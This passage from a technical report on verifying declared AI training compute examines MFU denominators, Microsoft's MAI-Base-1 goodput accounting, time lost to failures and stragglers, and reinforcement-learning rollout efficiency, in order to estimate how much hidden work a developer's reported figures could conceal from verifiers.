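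SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, lists the GB200's dense FP8 peak as 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, twice its dense 16-bit peak. The headline FP8 figure on Nvidia's specification page is 720 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a rack of 72 chips, or 10,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip. This is twice the SemiAnalysis figure because, like the 16-bit headline figure, it assumes sparse arithmetic, which is unrelated to sparse models.

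A fair denominator for a mixed run lies between the two dense peaks. Of the six operations per active parameter and token, Microsoft did two in FP8 in the forward pass and two in FP8 when passing the error back through the layers. It did the last two, which work out the change to each parameter, in BF16. At full speed, the six operations would take

4 / (5 × 10^15) + 2 / (2.5 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^-15 seconds

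which is a combined peak of 3.75 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This ignores attention and a few layers that Microsoft kept in higher precision.

| Denominator | Peak per chip (FLOP/s) | MFU of the same run |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense (Microsoft's choice) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 20% |
| Mix of formats actually used | 3.75 × 10^15 | 13% |
| 8-bit, dense | 5 × 10^15 | 10% |
| 8-bit, sparse headline figure | 10 × 10^15 | 5% |

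The choice of row doesn't affect the slack as long as the reported and attainable MFU share a denominator, because the formula uses only their ratio. Mixing denominators can hide a lot of slack. In a benchmark, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on GB200s at 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Dividing this by the 8-bit peak gives 21 percent, which would suggest that Microsoft, at 20 percent, had almost nothing to gain. With the denominator Microsoft used, the benchmark's MFU is 42 percent, more than twice Microsoft's.

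Verifiers can avoid this by asking for useful FLOP/s per chip instead of a percentage, but they would still need to know the number format. In BF16, the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark ran at 857 trillion FLOP/s, so FP8 made it only 22 percent faster even though it doubles the chip's peak. A developer that declared BF16 and secretly used FP8 would free about 18 percent of its hours with this sparse model, compared with 37 percent for the dense Llama design.

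### The 51 lost hours

Microsoft AI reports 90.0 percent goodput for the pretraining run, with 51 hours of overhead. It itemises about three quarters of them.

| Overhead | Hours | Share stated by Microsoft | Hours divided by 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at reduced MFU | 18 | 35% | 35% |
| Not training at all | 14 | 27% | 27% |
| Repeating steps after a failure | 6.5 | 15% | 13% |
| Not itemised | 12.5 | (23%) | 25% |

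The third row doesn't add up. Fifteen percent of 51 hours is 7.7 hours, and 6.5 hours would be 15 percent of about 43. This is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier total, and the difference comes to fewer than 10,000 chip-hours. The 12.5 hours without a category matter more, at about 100,000 chip-hours. (Microsoft calls the third category "recomputation", but it means redoing training steps since the last checkpoint, not repeating the forward pass to save memory.)

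The largest category, reduced MFU, is also the hardest to check. Microsoft attributes it to saving checkpoints, network trouble, memory pressure and changes in hardware health. The 18 hours are a loss relative to full speed, so the slow periods lasted much longer. A run 10 percent slower than normal, for instance, would take 180 hours to lose 18. A hidden job competing for the same chips or network could produce a similar entry in the accounts.

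Microsoft counts slow running as lost time, but many simpler measures of reliability would not. A developer who subtracted only the 14 hours without training would report 97 percent for the same run. Multiplying that figure by the 20 percent MFU of normal running would overstate the useful work.

### Matching the recipe to the hours

Microsoft doesn't publish the run's length, and the training time entry in Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* reads "The provider has not supplied this information." But the goodput figures imply it. If 51 hours were 10 percent of the total, the run took about 510 hours, or 21 days, of which 459 hours were the ideal duration. Because the two published figures are rounded, the total could be anywhere from about 502 to 518 hours. At 510 hours, 8,192 chips would have used 4.18 million chip-hours.

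The recipe count is 6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The layer sizes in the technical report multiply out to 34.7 billion active parameters, so an outsider can check that input. The chips would have done 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 510 hours at their 16-bit peak. The recipe count is 16.6 percent of that, somewhat below the 18 percent that comes from multiplying 20 percent MFU by 90 percent goodput.

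The difference comes from attention, which Microsoft includes in its MFU and 6ND leaves out. In a text of 16,384 tokens, 13 of the model's 78 layers compare each token with everything before it, and the other 65 compare it with only the previous 512 tokens. With 80 attention heads of size 128, the necessary comparisons add about 8 percent to the 6ND count.

| Attention counted | Total FLOP | Share of peak over 510 hours | MFU over the 459 ideal hours |
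|---|---|---|---|
| None (6ND) | 6.25 × 10^24 | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| Necessary comparisons only | 6.76 × 10^24 | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Including later tokens in the 13 full layers | 7.15 × 10^24 | 19.0% | 21.1% |

The middle row matches Microsoft's figures almost exactly. This is partly luck, since Microsoft gives its MFU only as approximately 20 percent, but the match supports the assumption that the 510 hours cover pretraining alone. After pretraining, Microsoft used the same number of chips to train the model on another 3.4 trillion tokens in longer texts. If the 510 hours included that stage, MFU would have to be nearly 23 percent.

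The match shows only that Microsoft's token count, MFU and goodput are consistent with one another. Because Microsoft calculates MFU from its own step times, the match can't show that the chips did nothing else.

Microsoft also used some recomputation but doesn't say how much. Full recomputation would have put HFU at about 27 percent, so the actual HFU was between 20 and 27 percent.

The number of chips installed could also be confused with the number used. Like Reflection, Microsoft used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest as spares for failures. The run's 128 racks would have had 1,024 spare chips. Over 510 hours, that is about 520,000 chip-hours not included in the 4.18 million.

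### Other mixture-of-experts runs

One run can't establish that 20 percent is normal, so Trinity Large, a model by the American start-up Arcee AI, serves as a second test. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The report gives no chip-hours or MFU, but VentureBeat quotes Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, as saying that pretraining took 33 days, and The Decoder reports the same duration.

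Thirty-three days on 2,048 chips is 1.6 million chip-hours. The FLOP count from the training recipe is 1.3 × 10^24, about 10 percent of what the chips could have done in that time at a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each. Including attention adds at most 19 percent to the count, which raises utilization to at most 12 percent.

| Model | Design | Chips | Chip-hours | 6ND as a share of 16-bit peak, whole run |
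|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | up to 16,384 | 30.8 million | 34.5% |
| MAI-Base-1 | Mixture of experts | 8,192 | 4.2 million (inferred) | 17% |
| Beam | Mixture of experts | 6,144 | 3.2 million | 13% |
| Trinity Large | Mixture of experts | 2,048 | 1.6 million | 10% |

Arcee had a strong reason to use its chips efficiently. According to The Decoder, the model cost about 20 million dollars, roughly half of all the venture capital the company had raised. Sirovatka and colleagues chose fewer, larger experts than they otherwise might have, because these run faster. But the B300s were brand new and broke down repeatedly, and some versions of the training software ran slowly on them. A later software upgrade made training about 5 percent faster. The 33 days include any time Arcee lost to failures, so MFU during normal running must have been higher than 10 to 12 percent. If a quarter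 of the time was lost, for example, it would have been 13 to 16 percent.

MAI-Base-1 is the most efficient of these three sparse models. A verifier who applied the usual 20 to 60 percent range to whole-run utilization would reject all of them.

The number of chip-hours Microsoft could have saved depends on what utilization it could have reached. If the final version could have run at 22 percent, as versions 2 and 3 did, the declared work would have needed about 380,000 fewer chip-hours. At the 42 percent reached in Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, it would have needed about 2.2 million fewer, a reduction of more than half.

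The second figure is almost certainly too high. Nvidia used 256 chips and forced the router to send every expert the same number of tokens, which removes the waiting that occurs in real training. Each chip also processed about 131,000 tokens per step, eight times as many as in Microsoft's run, where each chip processed a single text of 16,384 tokens before exchanging results with the others. But even 22 percent may have been unattainable, since Microsoft reached it with half as many chips and fewer than half as many experts.

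Software that predicts MFU from a model's design and cluster could narrow this range. Sarkar and colleagues built such a predictor and tested it against real training runs with up to 18 billion active parameters. Its average error was below 15 percent in each set of tests. If it predicted 20 percent for MAI-Base-1, an error of that size would mean an attainable MFU of up to 23 percent and a possible saving of about 550,000 chip-hours. However, Amazon calibrated the predictor on its own systems, and MAI-Base-1 has nearly twice as many active parameters as the largest model in those tests.

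## Time lost to failures and slow machines

Microsoft attributed about a tenth of MAI-Base-1's pretraining time to overhead, and Reflection lost nearly a quarter of Beam's. A verifier has to decide whether such figures are believable. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the time a well-run project should lose to outright failures, but the time lost to slow machines is harder to estimate.

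### What one failure costs

The chips in a large run work in step, so one failed chip usually stops them all. The operators, or their software, must notice the stoppage and find the faulty machine. They then swap in a spare, restart the software on every machine and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. The chips repeat the training done since that checkpoint. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), stopping, diagnosing and resuming a job can take from several hours to days.

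Saving a checkpoint also takes time, so the developer has to choose how often to do it. If each save costs c, saves are t apart, and failures come every M on average, the share of time lost is roughly

c/t + t/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, since a failure wipes out half an interval on average. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the approximation that John Young published in 1974:

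t = √(2 × c × M)

At that interval, the share lost is √(2c/M), before any time for detection and restart.

### Llama 3.1's failure record

Meta recorded 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024) converts this into one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour. The table applies Young's formula to both cases.

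| Time to save a checkpoint | Best interval, 16,384 chips | Time lost | Best interval, 100,000 chips | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 10% | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3.0% | 2.2 minutes | 7.5% |
| 2.4 seconds | 3.9 minutes | 2.1% | 1.6 minutes | 5.2% |

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate for Meta. The checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each of the 405 billion parameters, or 4,860 gigabytes, and Meta's storage could write 2,000 gigabytes per second. The 26 percent figure is the least reliable entry, because the formula assumes that failures are much less frequent than checkpoints.

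Restart time matters more as clusters grow. With six times as many chips, the loss in the table rises by a factor of about 2.5 (the square root of six), but the loss from restarts rises sixfold, because each failure causes the same delay however often the developer saves. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reloading Llama's checkpoint takes five minutes, which adds a loss of nearly 3 percent of training time at Meta's scale and about 17 percent at 100,000 chips.

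Developers can avoid much of this loss by keeping checkpoints in the memory of other chips instead of in central storage. Epoch AI calculates that saving four copies this way would take about a third of a second, which would cut the loss at 100,000 chips to about 2 percent, not counting restarts. A replacement machine could then load its data directly from a neighbour. Google DeepMind has described a similar method for its Gemini models. A developer with 100,000 chips therefore can't justify a large loss just because its cluster fails every half hour.

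### The 1 percent estimate

Erben and colleagues told EU regulators that failures every three hours reduced Llama's utilization by only an estimated 1 percent. Meta itself claimed an effective training time of more than 90 percent, which allows for a loss of up to 10 percent.

The 1 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis, which Erben co-wrote. Epoch AI applied the 2.1 percent loss in the table to Meta's MFU of 41 percent and got 40.1 percent, a drop of about one percentage point. The loss is still 2.1 percent of the run's time, so a verifier who deducted 1 percent from the chip-hours would remove only about half the loss Epoch AI estimated.

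Even 2.1 percent is too low as an estimate of all lost time. The formula behind it includes only saving and repeated work, although Epoch AI describes the figure as covering checkpointing and recovery. The formula also assumes that Meta saved at the ideal interval and that its storage ran at full speed. Adding the five-minute reload brings the loss to about 5 percent. That still excludes detection, diagnosis and the 47 interruptions that Meta planned for purposes such as maintenance.

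Meta's figure is the share of elapsed time that went to useful training, so it should include all of these losses. Ten percent of 54 days is 130 hours, or about 17 minutes for each of the 466 planned and unplanned interruptions. That is a plausible time for finding the fault, restarting 16,384 chips and redoing a few minutes of work. The chip-hours also fit a loss well above 2 percent. Counting only the attention computation that is necessary, Llama's declared training needed about 92 percent of the hours on Meta's model card.

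A loss of 2.1 percent is consistent with "more than 90 percent", but a verifier should treat it as a modeled estimate of the time checkpointing alone could take up, and assume a loss of 5 to 10 percent for the run. Even that range is based on an incomplete record, because 54 days on 16,384 chips is 21 million chip-hours, about two thirds of the model card's total.

### A 504-chip cluster in detail

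Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives a much fuller record of a smaller cluster. The cluster had 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers, and Lablup makes the software that allocated them. Between August and December 2025, the Korean developer Upstage used 60 of the servers (480 chips) to train Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. The other three servers were spares. Lablup analysed 55 days of hardware measurements, taken every 30 seconds, and 73 days of operating logs covering 224 sessions that used many servers at once.

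| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average running time between abnormal stops | 56.2 hours |
| Time to save a checkpoint, main training phase | 18 seconds |
| Interval between checkpoints, main training phase | 2.2 hours |
| Training lost per stop, average | 0.98 hours |
| Time to reload checkpoint and data, average | 33 minutes |
| Downtime after automatic restart, median of 4 cases | 1.9 hours |
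| Downtime after manual restart, median of 17 cases | 3.3 hours |

Lablup counted 23 abnormal stops in 1,294 hours, or one per 27,000 chip-hours. This is nearly twice Meta's rate per chip, but the count includes some runs that operators stopped on purpose, so the two rates are not quite comparable.

Young's formula gives a best interval between checkpoints of 45 minutes, a third of the actual interval. The longer interval raised the share of time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work only from 1.3 to 2.2 percent.

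Downtime wasted more time than repeated training did. Adding the median downtimes to the 0.98 hours of repeated training gives a loss of about 5 percent with automatic restarts and 7 percent with manual ones. The average must have been higher, since one manual recovery took 53 hours. Lablup can't give a measured total because nobody logged the training speed at each step.

The cluster lost little time to slow restarts because it stopped only about once every two days. If Meta had needed 1.9 hours to recover from each of its failures, which came three hours apart, it would have lost more than a third of its time.

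Several entries in Lablup's logs would mislead someone counting chip-hours:

- Sessions using 60 servers held the chips about 96.6 percent of the time, but holding chips is not the same as training. Of the 104 sessions that operators started by hand, only 13 got as far as training.
- Operators suspected some servers of being slow and gave them small jobs so that the scheduler would not choose them for the main run. Three servers account for more than half of all exclusions. In an allocation log, these placeholders would look like separate projects.
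- Lablup puts the cost of failed series of automatic restarts at "approximately 35 GPU-hours", which it equates with 2.7 percent of training time. Both can be right only if the 35 hours are for the whole cluster, which makes them about 17,000 chip-hours.

### Why one slow machine delays the rest

A machine that keeps working but runs slowly, known as a straggler, can waste more computing time than one that breaks. At every step, the chips must combine their results before any of them can continue. If one server takes ten seconds to do work that the others finish in eight, every step takes ten seconds, and thousands of chips sit idle for two seconds each time.

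Stragglers often trigger no alarm. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from Amazon's clusters. When one chip's network adapter failed, the communication software sent its traffic through another chip's adapter, and each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Heat also caused slowdowns; a chip at 77°C ran at 1.38 gigahertz, compared with 1.93 at 50°C. After Amazon began screening for such machines, average utilization rose by up to a factor of 1.7, and the variation in step time between runs fell from 20 percent to 1 percent. Before the screening, a 20 percent difference in step time between two similar runs would have been weak evidence of hidden work.

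Lablup cites two studies of how common stragglers are. *GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the 2024 preprint *Falcon*, examined a cluster at Alibaba. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined one at ByteDance.

| | Wu and colleagues (Alibaba) | Lin and colleagues (ByteDance) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 27, from July 2024 | 3,079, from January to May 2024 |
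| Chips per job | 512 to 1,024 | 128 or more |
| Cluster | Shared with many other kinds of work | Training only, with ample network capacity |
| Test for a slow job | Slow episodes found by inspecting the records | At least 10% slower than in a simulation without stragglers |
| Jobs affected | 59% | 42.5% |
| Cost | Average delay of 34.59% | 10.4% of all chip-hours |
| Usual cause | Network congestion | Uneven division of the work |

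The two figures are in different units. A job that takes 34.59 percent longer than it should wastes 26 percent of its chip-hours. Lablup treats this delay as the average for the 16 affected jobs. If that is right, and all 27 jobs would have used equal chip-hours without the delays, about 17 percent of their total chip-hours were wasted, which is still well above ByteDance's 10.4 percent.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the clusters. Alibaba's jobs shared network links with other users. Congestion alone slowed 13 of the 16 affected jobs, and congestion combined with slow chips slowed the other three. In one 1,024-chip job, congestion cut the speed by 80 percent, and an overheating chip then brought it down to a tenth of normal. Larger jobs were also more likely to slow down. When Wu and colleagues submitted small test jobs, 6 of 392 slowed down on a single server, compared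 with 43 of 107 on four servers. The 59 percent is a loose estimate because it comes from only 27 large jobs in a single month.

ByteDance had already removed most congestion, and Lin and colleagues looked for a broader range of delays, including those unrelated to faulty equipment. They recorded how long each operation took, replaced the times with a typical value for operations of the same kind, and simulated how fast the job would then have run. In 39 percent of jobs, most of the slowdown came from the last group of chips in the pipeline, which has an extra calculation to do. Texts of unequal length slowed about 21 percent of jobs. Faulty machines were the main cause in only 1.7 percent of slow jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

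Lin and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger jobs to lose more time, possibly because ByteDance's engineers monitor the largest ones closely. This makes it somewhat safer to apply the figures to frontier training, since frontier developers also have strong reasons to monitor their runs closely.

### Avoiding a double count

For most of ByteDance's jobs, taking an MFU from steady running and deducting 10.4 percent for stragglers, on top of 10 percent for failures, would count the straggler loss twice. Lin and colleagues found that nearly all steps in a slow job were slow by about the same amount. A pipeline with uneven work is uneven at every step, so the developer's measured MFU already includes the loss.

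Congestion and overheating slow machines intermittently, so a developer that reports the MFU from a good hour leaves out their effect. Its goodput reflects these slowdowns only if it counts slow running as lost time, as Microsoft does.

Persistent stragglers still matter for slack because they affect the attainable MFU. ByteDance's engineers made one job 9.9 percent faster by moving layers between groups of chips.

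### A defensible range, and the logs to support it

For a large run on a cluster used mainly for training, a loss of 5 to 20 percent relative to the run's own steady speed is defensible, and 10 percent is a reasonable default. Meta's claims and Lablup's medians support the lower end. Beam is near the upper end, having lost about a sixth of its time, excluding the days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. A developer can honestly report a larger loss, as Alibaba did, but should then be able to itemise it. Time when chips sat idle because no job needed them should be counted separately.

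A developer that lost 5 percent of its chip time but claimed to have lost 20 percent could do extra work equal to 19 percent of what it declared. Claiming an MFU of 20 percent when the real figure was 40 would allow much more, because the developer could do twice the work it declared. But 15 percent of Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours is still 4.6 million, three times what Meta used for its 8B model.

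Four kinds of log would document most of the loss:

- **Training steps.** A log with the time, step number and tokens processed shows every stop, every slow period and every repeated step. Lablup recommends recording tokens per second in future runs, which takes only a simple change of settings.
- **Job allocation.** The scheduler records which servers each job held and when, including failed starts and placeholder jobs.
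- **Storage traffic.** Lablup identified 523 checkpoints solely from bursts of writing to storage, and reloads from bursts of reading. These records are useful because the training software doesn't produce them, so a developer would have to falsify them separately.
- **Hardware faults and repairs.** These can confirm the cause of a stop, but they are incomplete. Of the 21 machine failures that Lablup examined, only 10 had an error code that identified the server and the time. A verifier who demanded a code for every failure would have rejected half of them.

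Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept aggregates, such as average utilization and total running time, because logs from 100,000 individual chips would be unwieldy. Aggregates help little here, because the total running time is the same whether the missing hours went to restarts or to another project. The step log is more manageable than chip logs because its length depends on the number of steps, not the number of chips. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would have about a million lines.

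## Reinforcement learning, where efficiency varies most

In pretraining, every chip does the same kind of work, so a single MFU figure can describe the whole run. Reinforcement learning splits the chips between two jobs. Some use the current model to generate many attempts, called rollouts, at each task, such as a maths problem or a software repair. A grader scores the rollouts, and the other chips, called the learner, adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The generating chips then load the new parameters and continue.

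In reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate text. Microsoft AI's largest job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,864 GB300 chips, with 4,096 for generation and 768 for the learner. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used up to 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for the learner, and the ratio of generation to learner chips went from 3.9 to 5.4 over the campaign.

### One job, several utilization figures

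Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because it needs only the forward pass, while training on a token takes about six. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses these multipliers in its MFU formulas. If each token passes once through Microsoft's generating chips and once through its learner, the generating chips do a third of the learner's operations. There are 5.3 times as many generating chips as learner chips, so their utilization is a sixteenth of the learner's.

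The table assumes that the learner reaches 20 percent utilization, as MAI-Base-1 did in pretraining. That figure is generous for long texts. The last column allows for discarded rollouts and for text that the chips process more than once.

| Chips counted | Each token generated once and trained on once | Four tokens processed for each one trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Learner (768) | 20% | 20% |
| Generation (4,096) | 1.25% | 5% |
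| Whole job (4,864) | 4.2% | 7.4% |

A developer could honestly report 20 percent or 4 percent utilization for the same job, depending on what the figure covers. Published figures often cover only the learner. *Planner-R1* (2025) says that verl, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, calculates MFU over the time that chips spend updating the model and excludes generation. *ThunderSync* (2026) also counts only the learner's chips and operations, but it divides by the full length of each step, including time spent waiting for rollouts. A learner that runs at 20 percent while updating and waits half the time would score 20 percent by verl's method and 10 percent by *ThunderSync*'s. Both figures would leave out the 84 percent of Microsoft's chips that generate text.

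### Why generating text uses a chip poorly

In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can use each parameter it loads from memory on thousands of tokens. In generation, the chip can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. Each step therefore adds only one token to each text, but the chip still has to read all the active parameters.

In a dense model with N parameters in BF16, each parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for every text in the batch. With B texts in the batch,

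operations per byte = (2 × N × B) / (2 × N) = B

An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. To reach its peak, it must do about 295 operations for every byte it reads. When generating 32 texts at once, it does only 32 operations per byte, so its utilization can't exceed about 11 percent. With a single text, the limit is 0.3 percent. Splitting the model across several chips doesn't raise these limits, because it divides the reading and the arithmetic equally.

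This is an example of a roofline model. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives a formula in which a step takes as long as the slower of moving the data and doing the arithmetic. Below 295 texts, the H100 takes longer to move the data than to do the arithmetic.

Long texts lower the ceiling further. The chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them, and it has to read this cache at every step. Each text has its own cache, so adding texts to the batch adds reading as well as arithmetic.

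Microsoft designed MAI-Base-1 to keep the cache small. Only 13 of its 78 layers attend to the whole text, and each of these stores 4,096 bytes per token in BF16. Even so, a text of 131,072 tokens has a cache of about 7 billion bytes. The active parameters take up 69 billion bytes, so the caches of ten such texts take up more memory than the parameters. The table gives the highest utilization an H100 could reach on a dense model with the same attention design and 34.7 billion parameters, counting attention as useful work.

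| Texts generated together | Very short texts | 16,384 tokens each | 131,072 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 11% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| 128 | 43% | 17% | 6.2% |
| 295 | 100% | 22% | 6.5% |

In the last column, no number of texts would raise the ceiling above 7 percent. A developer would also have difficulty reaching the bottom row, because 295 texts of that length would need about 2.1 trillion bytes of cache memory. Microsoft AI identifies cache memory as the main bottleneck for tasks with a single long answer.

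Mixture-of-experts models lower the utilization ceiling further, because different texts use different experts. If MAI-Base-1 picked each token's 8 experts at random from 512, 32 texts would use about 203 experts per step. The chips would then have to read about 393 billion parameters, although each text uses only 34.7 billion. For very short texts, this would cut the ceiling from 11 percent to about 1 percent. The developer would have to generate 2,048 texts together to give each expert as many tokens as a dense model's parameters get from 32. Developers approach such batch sizes by pooling texts across many chips.

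### Measured generation speeds

Measurements show a similar spread. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that an audio-language model on one H100 ran at 0.096 percent MFU with ordinary software that handled requests one at a time. Software that batched the requests raised this to 9.95 percent, about a hundred times as high, with the same model and chip.

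*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which describes a planning tool for text generation, assumes an MFU of 30 percent for generation on an H100, 18 percent on an A100 and 8 percent on Nvidia's L40S. For reading prompts, where chips can process many tokens at once, it assumes 45 percent on an H100. These figures are constants taken from published benchmarks. By the calculation above, reaching 30 percent would require at least 89 short texts per batch.

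Reflection's tests of the finished Beam model are more relevant here. On eight B300 chips in BF16, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, each chip generated 211 tokens per second while each user received 50 tokens per second. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that is 0.4 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak. If the chips also processed every prompt in full, the total is about 4 percent. The speeds imply that the eight chips handled roughly 34 requests at a time. A developer generating rollouts doesn't have to serve users quickly and could run larger batches, so Reflection probably achieved higher utilization in training.

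The number format also matters more here than in pretraining. When Reflection stored the experts in a 4-bit format and ran each copy of Beam on four chips instead of eight, output per chip rose sixfold at the same speed per user. At Beam's speeds, a developer that declared BF16 rollouts but generated them in 4 bits could free more than 80 percent of the hours, compared with 18 to 37 percent for secret use of FP8 in pretraining. The drawback is that reinforcement learning becomes unstable when the generating chips and the learner calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Microsoft AI used BF16 for both generation and learning after finding lower-precision formats less stable.

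### Waiting for the longest rollouts

The calculation so far assumes that the batch stays full, but in synchronous reinforcement learning, the simplest arrangement, it shrinks as rollouts finish. All the chips generate rollouts, wait for the last one to finish, and then switch to updating the model. Most rollouts are short and a few are very long, so many chips are idle by the end of the wait.

Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, measured the cost on small clusters, from four L40S chips to eight H200s. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and a 7-billion-parameter model on writing database queries. On the H200s, 99 percent of the database rollouts finished within 36 seconds, but the slowest took 157. Across the four combinations of task and hardware:

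- chips sat idle for 12.7 to 30.0 percent of all chip-hours
- shrinking batches wasted another 2.5 to 9.8 percent
- switching between generation and training took 0.2 to 3.6 percent

That left 57 to 83 percent of the throughput that Jacob and colleagues considered attainable. These percentages are relative to a practical optimum, not the chip's peak. They based the optimum for generation on a test that ran all of a step's rollouts on a single chip, which keeps the batch as full as possible, and assumed the training phase needed no improvement.

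Other set-ups lost more chip time. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that chips were idle for 17 to 57 percent of the time spent on rollouts, which took up 50 to 76 percent of each training step, so this idle time was at most 43 percent of the whole step. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports a loss of about half of all GPU time in one record of training a 32-billion-parameter model. Differences in maximum answer length probably explain much of this spread.

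The end of each batch is the least efficient part. In the records that *BatchGen* (2026) analyses, the last few rollouts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took 30 to 80 percent of the generation time. During that time, at most one rollout was active for every two chips. By the calculation above, utilization would have been under 1 percent.

Ordinary monitoring tools would show the idle chips. *RollPacker* (2025) tracked how busy the processing units were on 32 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, during training of a 14-billion-parameter model. The reading peaked near 80 percent at the start of each batch and fell to zero as the short answers finished. Such readings can include time spent waiting for memory, so a reading of 80 percent is compatible with an MFU of a few percent.

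Large developers avoid most of the waiting by running asynchronously. The chips generating rollouts start new tasks while the slow rollouts continue, and the learner trains on whatever has finished. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for asynchronous training, generation has to pause only when new parameters arrive. Reflection could hardly have trained Beam without this approach, because although the median rollout took 12 minutes, about one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours.

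Even an asynchronous system can leave chips idle while the model waits for a tool, such as a test suite, to finish running. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training models to use tools, initially applied a single limit to both rollouts in progress and rollouts waiting for an environment. Limiting the two separately raised generation from 147 to 410 tokens per second on the same hardware. A developer that declared the lower speed and secretly made this change could generate about 2.8 times as many tokens as it declared.

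### Rollouts that never reach the learner

Asynchronous training keeps the chips busier, but some of what they generate is never used for training. The declared recipe may list only the rollouts that the learner used, in which case the generating chips did considerably more work than the recipe shows.

**Trial attempts.** Microsoft AI first generates 16 attempts at each task and grades them. If fewer than 5 percent or more than 80 percent succeed, it drops the task, because a task the model nearly always fails or solves teaches it little. Otherwise it generates the full set of 128. Suppose one task in four passes. The chips then generate 48 attempts at dropped tasks for every 128 at a task that passes, which is 27 percent of the total. If one in ten passes, the share is 53 percent. Microsoft also drops a task after the full set if its success rate falls outside 10 to 80 percent, which wastes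 all 128 attempts.

The technical report is ambiguous about whether the full set of 128 attempts includes the 16 trial attempts. The description of the training method includes them, but the description of the software has 128 additional attempts. The second reading would mean 12.5 percent more rollouts for every task that passes, and a verifier could easily miss them.

**Out-of-date rollouts.** The learner keeps changing the model while a long rollout is under way. Microsoft sends new parameters to the generating chips after every five learner steps and discards any rollout produced by a model more than eight such updates old. Reflection lets rollouts continue under the new parameters, but it sets a deadline for each type of task and discards rollouts that miss it. Slow rollouts tend to be long, so the share of tokens lost is larger than the share of rollouts lost. If 2 percent of rollouts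 are discarded and each is ten times as long as the others, they account for 17 percent of the tokens.

Microsoft AI expects servers to crash, hang or slow down regularly when thousands of chips are generating text. When a request fails partway, the software retries it on another server, which may have to regenerate the tokens already produced. Reflection describes one fault that took down several racks and caused the loss of about 7 percent of the rollout groups in a batch.

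**Weight transfer.** Each update sends the new parameters from the learner to every copy of the model. For MAI-Thinking-1, that is about 1.9 trillion bytes per copy. Microsoft AI acknowledges that generating chips sit idle during the transfer, and the company limits the delay by updating separate groups of servers in parallel. Reflection updates after every learner step, so it makes more transfers.

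These losses all change during a run, so an efficiency measured in one week could be wrong for the next. Microsoft raised the maximum rollout length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in stages, and Reflection changed its task mix five times.

### Why cached tokens should not count

A verifier might try to avoid these problems by counting two operations per active parameter for each token the generating chips process. For tasks with many turns, this estimate can be badly wrong in the other direction.

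A model that repairs software works in turns, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The whole history is submitted again at every turn, but the chips normally still have the key-value cache for the earlier part, known as the prefix, and process only what is new. Microsoft AI reports that 97 to 98 percent of the tokens submitted in its multi-turn work come from the cache.

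In a rollout of 80 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, the first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 80,000, for a total of 3.24 million. Only 80,000 of these are new, so the cache supplies 97.5 percent. A count based on submitted tokens would overstate the work by a factor of about 40. The chips still read the cache when they generate, which requires memory traffic and attention computation but not another pass of the cached tokens through all the parameters.

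The inflated count would help a developer hide other work. If the verifier credited the developer with 3.24 million tokens' worth of work per rollout, most of the credited computing could have been used for something else.

Counting each token of the finished rollouts once can undercount the tokens processed, however. When new parameters arrive during one of Beam's rollouts, the cache no longer matches the model, so the chips reprocess the entire history at the next turn. Reflection found that newly processed input exceeded generated text for much of the run, even though the cache supplied more than 94 percent of submitted tokens. A verifier therefore needs separate totals for generated tokens, newly processed input and cached input. Microsoft switches prefix caching off for single-turn tasks to save memory, so the cached total for those tasks should be close to zero.

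### How much wider the range is

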